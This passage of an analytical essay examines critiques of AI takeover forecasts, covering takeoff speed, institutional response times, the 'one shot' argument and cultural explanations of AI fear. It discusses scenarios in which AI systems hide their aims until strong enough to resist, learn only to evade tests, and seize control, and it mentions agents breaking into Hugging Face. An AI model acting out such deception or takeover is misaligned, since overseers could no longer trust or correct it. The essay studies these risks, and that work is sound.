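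Harford argues more broadly that forecasters notice spectacular inventions and overlook cheap ones. His examples in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *What we get wrong about technology* include paper, barbed wire and the shipping container. Printing books became profitable only once printers had cheap paper, and barbed wire let settlers fence the American west. If he is right, cheap and unimpressive AI may change the world more than any of the more advanced systems built before superintelligence.

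### Earlier versions

Brooks had made part of this argument fifteen years earlier. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), an interview about his book *Flesh and Machines*, he said that over the next 20, 30 or 40 years engineers would build robots one after another, keep the features they liked and put controls on "uppity robots". He thought a lone genius was about as likely to build a monster as to build a Boeing 747 in his backyard. He said the outcome would not "jump up and surprise us", because people would be making decisions all along. He did not complain in the interview that forecasters leave the rest of the world unchanged.

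In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks also gives a different reason not to worry about "mere robots taking over from us". People will be able to redesign their own bodies to match any robot, he writes in a passage reproduced in Stanford University's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) had already predicted that there would be no purely human population for robots to take over from. People with implants would stay a step ahead of the robots, and fairly soon schools might have to stop pupils from switching on their internet implants during entrance exams. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) combined the two reasons, arguing that powerful AI would not come from a sudden "big bang" because it was already evolving together with people.

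More than 25 years after the first of these predictions, schools do not have that problem with entrance exams. Including social change in a forecast doesn't make it accurate. Brooks avoided the mistake he later criticised by letting people change along with the machines, but he still got the change wrong.

### Slow deployment

The seventh mistake on Brooks's list is to assume that people adopt new technology quickly. A company can add features to its website almost hourly, because copying software costs next to nothing and the company can withdraw a faulty version. Physical equipment is expensive, so its owners keep it for a long time. In 2017, the US Air Force was still flying a model of the B-52 bomber introduced in 1961, and planned to fly it until at least 2040. Brooks had seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, from 1990. The controllers in most factories imitate the electrical relays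 that such controllers began to replace in 1968, and a large manufacturer of them told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

Brooks uses this against the story of a machine that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. A new AI can't simply take control of a factory, because consultants first have to work out how the existing system is wired, and then tradespeople have to rewire it. This is an obstacle for a machine that needs to produce things, and it supports Cotra's point that AI will depend on human labour until it has its own factories and robots. It is less of an obstacle for a machine that does damage through software, which Brooks himself says spreads very quickly.

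Slow deployment is also in tension with the argument about the newspaper at breakfast. Brooks says that the world will have changed greatly before superintelligence arrives, but also that the world changes very slowly. Both can be true if superintelligence is a long way off, as he thinks it is. He told the writer Martin Ford that he was not afraid of superintelligence "anytime soon", since nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. When Ford asked when there would be an even chance of general human-level AI, Brooks guessed 2200.

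By 2200, even the bombers and factory controllers will presumably be gone. But if superintelligence arrived in 2035, the B-52s would probably still be flying and most of today's houses would still be standing, so a book set in the present would have much of the physical background right. Defences would also change slowly. A factory that upgrades its controllers once every seven years may wait years for a security fix.

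Brooks has already misjudged how fast software would improve. In 2017, he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. By 2026, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. In a 2025 blog post, Brooks still applied his list of mistakes and called the excitement about generative AI and humanoid robots hype. His point about hardware has held up better, but he needs to be right about both software and hardware to support a date as late as 2200.

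### An unreliable forecast and a safer world

Brooks's objection combines two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The *forecasting claim* is that a forecast is unreliable if it puts a future machine into an unchanged society. The *safety claim* is that the changes in society will make people safer.

The forecasting claim is easy to accept, since Tegmark's story of the Omega team already looks dated less than ten years after he published it. But the claim is no reason for comfort, just as learning that a bridge inspection was worthless is no reason to think the bridge is safe.

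Suppose a book puts the chance of a takeover at 60% in a society like today's, and a critic points out that society will be different. Perhaps half of the ways it could change would lower the chance to 30%, because people would have better computer security and loyal AI systems of their own. The other half might raise it to 90%, because people would have connected AI to weapons and power stations and forgotten how to manage without it. The average is still

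$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 60\%.$$

The objection that society will have changed by then makes a forecast of extinction less certain, but it isn't a reason to think the risk is lower. To justify a lower estimate, the critic has to show that helpful changes are more likely, or larger, than harmful ones.

Forecasts that are close to certain are an exception. If a book puts the chance of extinction at 99%, correcting a mistaken assumption about society can lower that figure a lot but can hardly raise it. So the forecasting claim counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extinction would almost certainly follow if anybody built superintelligence. Even so, the corrected figure could be 50%, which would still be a serious risk.

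Optimistic forecasts are no more reliable. Brooks approvingly quotes Harford's remark that forecasting technology is an entertaining but fruitless game. If so, it is also fruitless to forecast that arrogant, annoying and grumpy machines will appear in that order and give everybody time to prepare.

The safety claim assumes that people will notice what is wrong with one generation of machines and correct it before a later generation makes the correction useless. Brooks's favourite example makes this assumption easy to miss. He says people have lived with horses for thousands of years, although horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own, and nobody has ever proved a theorem about them. But horses changed little from one century to the next, so riders could rely on what their grandparents had learned. Whether people could learn to live with machines in the same way depends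 on how long each kind of machine stays around.

### Christiano's definition of slow

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has stated the premise about speed in a form that economists could check. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In the definition as AI Impacts, a research group, quotes it, output also doubles over eight years before it first doubles within two.

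Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. At 3% a year, roughly the normal rate, doubling takes 23 years. A four-year doubling would be an economic upheaval far beyond anything people have experienced, and Christiano expects it to come before the most powerful machines. He thinks his disagreement with believers in fast takeoff is mostly about the period before those machines arrive. He expects weaker AI systems to have "radically transformed the world" by then. Brooks says nearly the same about the lesser machines.

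The definition is strict. Suppose output grows by 3% in each of two years, then by 10%, then by 30%, and then by 100%. Over the four years before the last one, it rises by

$$1.03 \times 1.03 \times 1.10 \times 1.30 - 1 \approx 52\%.$$

That is not a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, although people had two years of extraordinary growth as a warning.

The word "slow" is also easy to misunderstand. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could take several years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Brooks expects people to have many decades, so evidence for Christiano's slow takeoff would not be enough to confirm Brooks's optimism.

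Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's picture. Commenting on Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", he wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In his view, nobody would ever see growth of 3,000% a year. He was willing to apply Christiano's test if a machine that consumed and transformed the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He would then argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

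The simplest reply to Brooks is that a fast takeoff leaves no time to adapt. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will have changed the economy very little when humanity dies out, and daily life may well look much as it does now. The unchanged society in the books is then part of the forecast rather than an oversight. A machine that appeared this suddenly would be more like Brooks's aliens than an ordinary new product. But Yudkowsky first has to show that a fast takeoff is likely, and the evidence about diminishing returns and bottlenecks makes it doubtful that one would be over in seconds.

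### Progress that is gradual and still too quick

World output may be a poor guide to how much time people have. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. AI could develop gradually for years without having a large effect on total output until just before the AI-driven part overtook the rest.

Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the economy and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. AI is only about 7% of the economy after four years, but nearly two-thirds after seven. Somebody who watched only total output would see little change for several years and then very rapid growth. A government that waited for that growth to show in the economic figures before acting would start late. A machine might also be able to take control of something vital, such as a communications network, before it had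 added much to output.

Gradual progress can be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the points a millimetre away. Tom Davidson, whose model the post discusses, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

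If AI went from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in three years, people would have the lesser machines that Brooks promises, but not for long. A parliament that began work on a law at the start of that period and put it into effect two years later would have one year left. It might have time to correct the law once, but it would have to do so in less than a year.

### What can happen in two years

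A simple calculation shows how much the machines could change while an institution responds to them. Let $R$ be the response time, from the day officials recognise a problem to the day their remedy takes effect. Let $D$ be the time in which some measure of AI capability doubles. During the response, that measure grows by a factor of

$$2^{R/D}.$$

The table uses a response time of two years and measures AI by the length of task it can complete. A doubling time of four months is close to several recent estimates, seven months is close to the average since 2019, and two years is the doubling time for transistor counts under Moore's law.

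| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length | A one-hour limit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | 64 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | 11 hours |
| 2 years | 1 | 2-fold | 2 hours |

If the doubling time is two years, officials who design a rule for machines that can do an hour's work will, two years later, be applying it to machines that can do two hours' work. The same rule will probably be adequate. If the doubling time is four months, the rule will by then apply to machines that can complete more than a week and a half of full-time work without help. Brooks's premise therefore looks reasonable for the slowest of these rates and doubtful for the fastest.

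Faster institutions would help a great deal. If they took six months to respond instead of two years, task length would grow only 2.8-fold in that time, even at the fastest rate. The kind of remedy also matters. A safety test designed around one model's weaknesses may be useless for a model three generations later. A licence requirement for data centres above a certain size can stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on what the models can do, although more efficient software would gradually weaken it.

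Danger does not rise in proportion to the multiples in the table. A machine that can do 64 hours of bookkeeping is not 64 times as dangerous as one that can do an hour of it. Danger depends on which tasks the machine can do, what it has access to, what it is trying to achieve and how good the defences are. It may also increase in jumps. Suppose that breaking into a particular power company takes an expert ten hours. Three doublings raise the machine's limit from one hour to eight and leave the company almost as safe as before. A fourth raises it to sixteen hours, which puts the break-in within the machine's limit.

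A model completes tasks at its limit only half the time, so a plan that required ten such tasks to each succeed on the first try would work about once in a thousand attempts. Models that can check their work and try again would do better. The defenders' AI also improves during the same two years, so the company may have found and closed the gap in its security by the time the machine can use it. The table shows how out of date a response could be when it takes effect, and people could be in more or less danger by then than when they began the response.

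### Only one attempt counts

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply to Brooks that doesn't rely on the machine arriving overnight. When a bridge or a rocket fails, engineers usually learn from it and design the next one better. But if the first machine strong enough to kill everyone has the wrong aims, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Engineers therefore have to succeed at the first attempt, using methods tested only on weaker machines. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review of *Superintelligence*, finds the same idea in Bostrom, who says people will have one chance to influence the machine before it takes over.

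Suppose that each method of controlling a machine has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, and that engineers who fail can try another one. After five tries, the chance that at least one method has worked is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

If the first failure is fatal, engineers have only a 30% chance of success. With Brooks's lesser machines, they can make their five tries safely. But what they learn from those machines matters more than how many there are, because a method that works on a lesser machine might not work on a superintelligent one. If a method has a 90% chance of carrying over, the engineers' overall chance of success is about 75%. If it has a 50% chance, their overall chance falls to about 42%.

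The argument also assumes that a failure would be fatal, and the objection about social change is strongest against this assumption. Whether a machine with the wrong aims can kill everyone depends on the defences it faces as well as on how capable it is. An attempt that would succeed in a world with one advanced AI and poor computer security might fail in a world with thousands of loyal AI systems, factories that nobody can control from outside and laboratories that check every order for DNA. People would then get a second chance to build a machine with the right aims, and they would have learned a lot from the first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would find a way round any defences, but this is harder to believe about the first machine that is just capable enough to try.

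Brooks distrusts this kind of reply. When he debates the dangers of AI, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He answers that this is not an argument, because nobody can refute claims about a technology imagined to be so advanced that it seems like magic. As an example, he describes handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not work out how it produced its pictures, so he would not know its limits. He might suppose that it could run for ever without charging or turn lead into gold.

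Brooks is right that a claim about unlimited power can't be tested. But Newton could also underestimate the phone. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that it could connect him instantly to people anywhere in the world. Someone who doesn't understand a technology may miss its most important abilities while imagining others it lacks, so the story is as much a warning to people who feel safe as to people who are afraid.

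### When experience misleads

Brooks assumes that the lesser machines will show people what to expect. His sequence runs from arrogant to annoying to grumpy to belligerent, with each machine visibly worse than the one before, so only very careless people would miss the trend.

The argument from instrumental convergence gives reason to expect a different sequence, because a machine that is too weak to resist does better by cooperating. Clumsy early systems would cause visible trouble, more capable ones would cooperate, and people would conclude that the problem was solved. In Bostrom's history of safer and safer machines, people get the experience that Brooks promises, but it harms them by making them wrongly confident that the machines are safe.

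Neither sequence is certain. For people to see only good behaviour, every capable machine would have to hide its aims, including the early ones that are not yet good at it. A machine that tried to deceive its makers too soon would probably get caught, and its makers would learn something. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not wait until they were unstoppable, which is some evidence for Brooks, though it doesn't show that people will learn the right lesson. If developers respond to each incident by training the models until the bad behaviour disappears from their tests, they may remove its cause, or they may only teach the models when to avoid it. Researchers would need a way to examine a model's aims directly to tell which had happened.

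### Leaving society unchanged on purpose

Every forecast leaves something out. Pacific Standard's reviewer, who does not admire Bostrom's predictions, notes that anyone making a prediction needs at least a few stable assumptions about the background. Without them, a forecaster often can't honestly predict anything. Yudkowsky and Soares defend setting their Sable story near the present in much the same way.

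A simplification is harmless if changing it would make little difference to the result. Ignoring the wind, for example, often makes little difference when calculating where a cannonball will land, but it matters for a feather. Social change likewise affects some of the four premises of the books' argument more than others. Whether a machine could have aims that ignore human welfare depends mainly on how its makers build and train it, and a different electoral system or a better telephone network would make no difference. Whether it would win a conflict depends on computer security, the number of other AI systems and how much people have handed over to machines. The books can therefore reasonably leave society unchanged when they discuss aims, but they need to show that their conclusion about the conflict holds for a range of different societies.

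A warning may also describe an unchanged society because its author wants people to change it. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking will kill him has not made a mistake if the patient quits and lives. Brooks says that "we will change our world along the way", but somebody has to notice the danger and persuade others to act on it. If the change happens, books like Bostrom's may be part of the reason. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) complained that newspaper articles attacking Bostrom often dwell on the limitations of present AI and miss his point. Even if highly intelligent machines are decades away, keeping them safe may be difficult enough that people should start work now.

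This defence works better for Bostrom and Barrat, who are trying to get people to prepare, than for Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares say that almost no preparation would be enough if somebody built the machine, so in their view most of the changes people might make wouldn't stop their warning from coming true. The only change they count on is a decision not to build it.

### Does the 2025 book need a fast takeoff?

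Clara Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares left out the part of their case that would answer Brooks. She counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI, but in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, she argues that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a fast takeoff and makes no argument for one. Yudkowsky defended fast takeoff at length in his older writings, but the book gives it two sentences in the introduction.

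Even so, she sees it in several places. It plays a large part in the story of Sable. It also supports the claim that people will have only one attempt, which makes sense only if today's systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches people nothing useful. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one attempt.

Collier also thinks the record so far is evidence against a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Brundage notes that Bostrom used the same comparison in *Superintelligence* to suggest that the two are close together on a scale that extends far beyond both. Language models have instead spent years between those levels, and their progress has followed fairly predictable trends. Those years have given people some of the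 experience with less capable machines that Brooks said they would have.

According to Collier, Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of her review that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees, because without some radical break she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Yudkowsky's denial is reasonable if it means only that a slow takeoff could still end in disaster. He and Soares describe one way this could happen in their alternative opening, where AI spreads gradually through the economy. Disaster could also follow if AIs behaved politely while hiding their aims, or if companies saw the danger but continued because they feared their rivals.

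But these routes depend on assumptions that a fast takeoff doesn't need. Either the machines have to deceive people for years without a failure that exposes them, or people have to see such failures and do too little about them. Each is possible, but neither is close to certain. If takeoff is slow, then, the book's argument supports a serious risk of extinction but doesn't establish the claim in its title.

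Collier also concludes a little too quickly that continuous progress, even when fairly fast, is enough to give people several attempts. Engineers at an AI company might get those attempts, since they can study each model as soon as they have trained it. But a parliament that takes two years to respond could miss several generations of models while it worked on a single law. So even if Yudkowsky is wrong about the three seconds, people could have time to learn from the lesser machines and still act too slowly.

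## The charge that the books project their authors' own culture

Brooks complained that forecasters imagine a future machine in present-day society. Other critics complain that forecasters model the machine itself on that society. They argue that the superintelligence in the books wants what people around the authors want, such as growth, conquest or eternal life, so the forecasts describe those people better than they describe any machine.

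A forecaster can answer Brooks by imagining a more realistic future society. That would not help if the machine's motives are borrowed from the writers' own culture, because the premise about the machine's aims would then be wrong.

### The machine as a company

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (BuzzFeed News, December 2017), begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI given the task of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and eventually destroys civilisation and covers the Earth's surface with strawberry fields. Chiang suspects that technologists find this believable because they know organisations that behave this way. Start-ups aim to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and gain a monopoly. When Uber needed drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car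 loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

Chiang considers the theory that technology companies spread fear of AI to distract people from the sale of their data. He rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain a lot from such a distraction, was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang calls the fears "probably genuine", but thinks they show only that technologists can't conceive of moderation as a virtue.

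His evidence is mostly a resemblance, and resemblances are easy to find. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander parodies the method by applying it to black holes. In his parody, physicists imagine stars that suck up everything nearby because superstar physicists like Einstein help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. Nobody would take this as evidence against black holes. Alexander also points out that Silicon Valley adopted the theory only after it had been developed by Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was then living in Chicago. The longer history supports him, since Good and Warwick were British academics and Butler published *Erewhon* about a century before the first software start-ups.

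The resemblance may even count against Chiang. The people in a company can question what they are doing, but he says capitalism does not reward them for it. If an organisation made up entirely of people can pursue a narrow goal in ways that harm everyone else, a machine with no human parts presumably could too. Chiang also says society has failed to teach companies ethics, which gives little reassurance about the AI they build.

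His one argument about the machines themselves is that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. The mathematician is a poor choice. A commenter on Slate Star Codex replied that if he cared only about theorems and had the power, he would turn the atoms in other people's bodies into part of his brain so that he could prove better ones. This is instrumental convergence, and it applies to theorems as well as strawberries because it depends on what helps to achieve a goal, not on how companies behave.

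Chiang's point about moderation is stronger. In Bostrom's example, a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips stops checking its count if each check carries a small penalty. An insatiable machine is therefore only one possible design, and an author who expects it has to explain why developers would choose it. A business culture that admires growth may have made that explanation seem unnecessary, but it could also lead companies to choose that design.

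### Becker on endless growth

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, makes a similar criticism of a whole movement in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He finds "endless capitalism of the most brutal sort" in tech billionaires' plans for an ever-growing society in space (quoted in Science News, *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*). He calls the outlook behind these plans the "ideology of technological salvation". According to the political scientist Henry Farrell in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), its believers expect technology to solve everything else once somebody has aligned AI and prevented the apocalypse. Becker includes Yudkowsky among them because Yudkowsky hopes for perfect health and immortality if AI goes well.

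Becker supports his criticism of growth by estimating that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, in 3,700 years people will need all the energy from every star in the observable universe. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026) quotes this estimate in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* The figure is plausible, since growth of 2.3% a year multiplies energy use by ten every century, and so by $10^{37}$ over 3,700 years.

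This is a good reply to Jeff Bezos, who fears that a civilisation will stagnate if its energy use stops growing, but a weak reply to a forecast of takeover, because growth could be fatal without being endless. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 10,000 times as much power as people now use, and a machine civilisation whose energy use grew by 2.3% a year would need only about four centuries to grow by that factor. If it took all that sunlight, people could grow no food, although it would still be very far from any limit set by the stars.

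Becker also objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. In *Becker*, a September 2026 interview in the Italian newspaper Domani, he traces the idea to eugenics, whose supporters treated intelligence as a number to be measured and increased. This is a fair objection to Warwick's argument about dominance and to Bostrom's formula, but the danger doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, the futurist David Wood (2025) imagines chimpanzees telling one another that people can't dominate them because no single number measures everything people do better. People would still be in control, even though the chimpanzees would be right about the number.

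Wood agrees with Becker that technology leaders overestimate their own abilities. But he objects that Becker dismisses Bostrom's views on AI because of his offensive remarks about race, and Musk's because of his naive plans for Mars. If Wood describes the book correctly, Becker is making a mistake, because someone's errors on one subject are a reason to check their claims about another, not to dismiss those claims unchecked.

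Becker did discuss the argument in his 2025 *Atlantic* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on "flat assertions and shaky analogies". Dave Karpf adds that they never properly define intelligence, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a post about the book and his conversation with Becker. The criticism of analogies is fair when applied to their comparison with evolution, but it doesn't apply to instrumental convergence, which isn't an analogy. Becker's title, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", also accuses them of unwittingly serving somebody else's interests.

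### Apocalypse and the fear of outsiders

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, thinks the pattern is much older than capitalism. He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their forecasts from Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four features:

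- The world is divided into mind and body, and likewise into software and hardware.
- The authors feel alienated from the human condition, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world will replace the present one. Moravec calls it the "Mind Fire", a civilisation of thinking machines that spreads across the universe.
- People will escape death by uploading their minds into machines.

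Geraci also finds a similar order of events in the Christian and technological accounts. In some Christian versions, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates a New Jerusalem. In the technological version, machines create a paradise on Earth and then replace biological life.

The pattern fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable badly because nobody is saved at the end. Yudkowsky does hope for immortality, however, which corresponds to the paradise that the story lacks.

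Moravec and Kurzweil use trends in computer hardware to argue that machines will match the brain. But even a perfect hardware forecast can't show that a person would survive as a program, because that depends on whether a copy of someone's mind is still that person. Geraci's explanation is most useful for the step from machines matching the brain to people surviving as programs, which may have seemed natural because of a very old hope of defeating death.

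An article published by the Social Science Research Council draws the much broader conclusion that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", on the grounds that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones. This doesn't follow. Nuclear war resembles the fire from heaven in ancient prophecies, and governments were still right to make policy about it. The long record of failed prophecies is a reason to distrust people who predict the end of the world, but if they give arguments, critics still need to answer them.

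The roboticist Ken Goldberg made a different comparison in a 2015 review for *Nature*, likening fear of the singularity, when machines surpass human abilities, to the "yellow peril" (opening reproduced in Siegel, 2015, *Countering singularity sensationalism*). The yellow peril was a racist panic in the late nineteenth-century United States, where people feared that Chinese immigrants would take their jobs. Goldberg's example of the modern fear is a newspaper article by four scientists, including Tegmark and Russell, who warned that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history.

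Goldberg's comparison is a useful warning against assuming that newcomers are hostile because they are unfamiliar. But the immigrants were human beings who wanted much the same things as their neighbours, and the panic depended on ignoring this. No one can assume that a machine would want the same things as people. Fear of newcomers is also sometimes justified, as it was for Native Americans who feared European settlers, and the comparison doesn't show which case AI resembles.

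Geraci and Robinson report that Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to their symposium, criticised Geraci for overlooking the history of race and colonialism. They accept that this history matters to the subject.

### Who gains from the warnings

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan focuses less on where the fear came from than on whom it helps. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that warnings of extinction make AI executives look like indispensable guardians who need huge investments and little regulation, while people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm monitors, get less public attention. Others had already made part of this case, including Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which described OpenAI's grand warnings as a marketing strategy.

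O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies stop talking about saving humanity when it gets in the way of profit. The episode suggests that OpenAI's board could not restrain the company, but that is no reason to think AI is safe. If AI is dangerous, a company that nobody can restrain increases the danger.

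He says the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. That describes Altman and Musk, but not most of the books' authors. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build a superintelligence, including the companies they supposedly help.

His claim about regulation has a similar problem. One of O'Sullivan's own examples is President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. According to Domani in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the American government to regulate AI and slow its development, but President Trump refused. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so the request doesn't prove that they are sincere. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a theory that the warnings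 serve to keep regulation away. In the same interview, Becker still thought that talk of extinction would give the companies more wealth and power.

O'Sullivan concedes that writers on superintelligence clarified real questions about control and long-term risk. He also suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that countries could agree to limit the most dangerous research. Someone who expected extinction could support both proposals.

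### When a belief's origin matters

The critics give very different accounts of where the fear comes from. Chiang points to start-ups, Geraci to scripture, O'Sullivan to the nuclear strategists of the Cold War, and Farrell to the alchemists of Renaissance Prague. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with Chris Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore points to science fiction, comic books and the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century. Several of these influences could have worked together, but with so many candidates it is hard to be confident about any one of them, and Alexander's warning about easy resemblances applies to them all.

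Even a correct account of a belief's origin doesn't show that the belief is false. It can show that other people's belief is poor evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears AI executives warn about it, and she assumes that they are three times as likely to do so if the danger is real. Her new odds are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{3}{9},$$

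or a probability of 25%. If she then learns that the executives would have given the warning anyway, because it attracts investors, she should go back to 10%. She has no reason to go down to zero. And if she had accepted an argument that she could check for herself, the executives' motives would make no difference to it.

A cultural explanation therefore matters most where an author gives no good reason for a machine's motive. The books contain passages of both kinds.

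| Passage | Reason for the machine's motive | Force of a cultural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's machine that calculates pi | It calculates more digits with more computers and none once it is switched off | Weak |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on AI that is "grown" | Training acts on behaviour and doesn't measure the aim behind it | Weak |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on pets, in Dineen's summary | The machine would not want flawed creatures | Strong |
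| Warwick's human slaves and farms | People treat less intelligent animals this way | Strong |
| Moravec's "mind children" | They are humanity's offspring and heirs | Strong |

Whitby suspects that writers project human motives onto machines, and Warwick's forecast that machines will keep human slaves is the clearest case. A superintelligence that could build robots would have little use for human slaves, since people are slow, need sleep and have to be fed. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people are almost never the most efficient solution also counts against the forecast, although it leads them to predict a worse outcome. Slavery was a human institution, and Warwick gives no good reason why a machine would revive it.

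If Moravec is wrong to think of machines as our children, the mistake makes his forecast more cheerful. Children often carry on their parents' culture because they grow up among people and share human feelings. A machine might have no interest in doing so. Removing the human motives that the books attribute to machines could therefore make the future look better or worse.

Beliefs can also change the world whether or not they are true. Farrell recalls the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists worked hard and accumulated capital because they feared damnation, and so helped to create the modern economy. Farrell thinks that hopes of salvation through AI may similarly have encouraged people to pay for models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive, though he isn't sure. He says OpenAI's founders thought the singularity was near and persuaded rich backers to act.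 If he is right, ideas that these books popularised helped to create the industry that the later books warn about. A forecast that accounts for social change would have to include the books' effect on their readers.

### Competition as the cause

Chiang argues that people who fear AI are imagining a ruthless company, while Garrison Lovely looks for that company in the AI industry itself in *Obsolete: The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*. On his website, Lovely rejects the choice between seeing AI as a present harm and seeing it as a threat to human existence. He takes loss of control seriously, and in September 2026 he published an article in *The Guardian* headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down".

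Lovely's combination of Becker's concern about corporate power with Yudkowsky's concern about control is unusual. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes much of the left for treating advanced AI as something to hate, mock and ignore, and quotes a podcast host who compared worrying about it to worrying that China might invent time travel. Yet the socialist magazine *Jacobin* praised Lovely's book for its "sensible ideas" about a technology that could entrench inequality, and *Publishers Weekly* thought he gave enough evidence to alarm even enthusiasts. Lovely chose these quotes for his website, so they reveal little about the book's weaknesses, but they show that readers can share both concerns.

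A race can make companies careless even if nobody in them wants to be. Suppose two companies can each spend six months testing a new model or release it immediately. If both test, each earns $50 billion. If only one tests, it earns $10 billion and its rival earns $80 billion. If neither tests, each earns $40 billion. Releasing immediately pays better whatever the other company does, so both skip the tests, and each earns $10 billion less than if both had tested. Once a model is earning that much, its owner will also be reluctant to switch it off at the first sign of trouble.

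Competition explains why companies might build and release a dangerous machine, but not what aims the machine would have. Lovely still needs an argument about those aims, such as instrumental convergence, to explain how a company's carelessness would lead to a takeover. Explaining how people could be sidelined requires no such argument, since every company might replace people for fear that its rivals would do so first.

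The outcome of such a race also depends on the law. If a government fined companies $50 billion for releasing an untested model, a company whose rival tested would earn $50 billion by testing and $30 billion by skipping the tests. If its rival didn't test, it would earn $10 billion by testing and lose $10 billion by skipping them. Both companies would then do better to test. An author who blames competition therefore has to forecast how governments will change the rules of that competition as the machines improve.

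## Forecasts in which society changes along with the machines

Some authors do forecast how work, government and war will change as machines improve. If Brooks is right that such changes protect people, these forecasts should be less alarming than those in books that leave society as it is. Some are, but in others the social changes themselves harm people.

### People who live off the machines

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec describes an economy in which companies replace their workers with cheaper robots and then replace their managers too. Any company that keeps people on loses business to automated competitors. Eventually, fully automated companies make almost everything, and people live on pensions that governments fund by taxing those companies. Governments keep lowering the retirement age until everyone receives a pension from birth. Voters also decide which laws the companies' machines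 must obey.

People in this future are comfortable but no longer matter to the economy. Their comfort depends on governments that can still tax the companies and voters who can still control those governments. Moravec expects almost everything about the economy to change but assumes that these political controls will keep working on Earth. In space, he expects companies to escape Earth's laws and turn into something much stranger.

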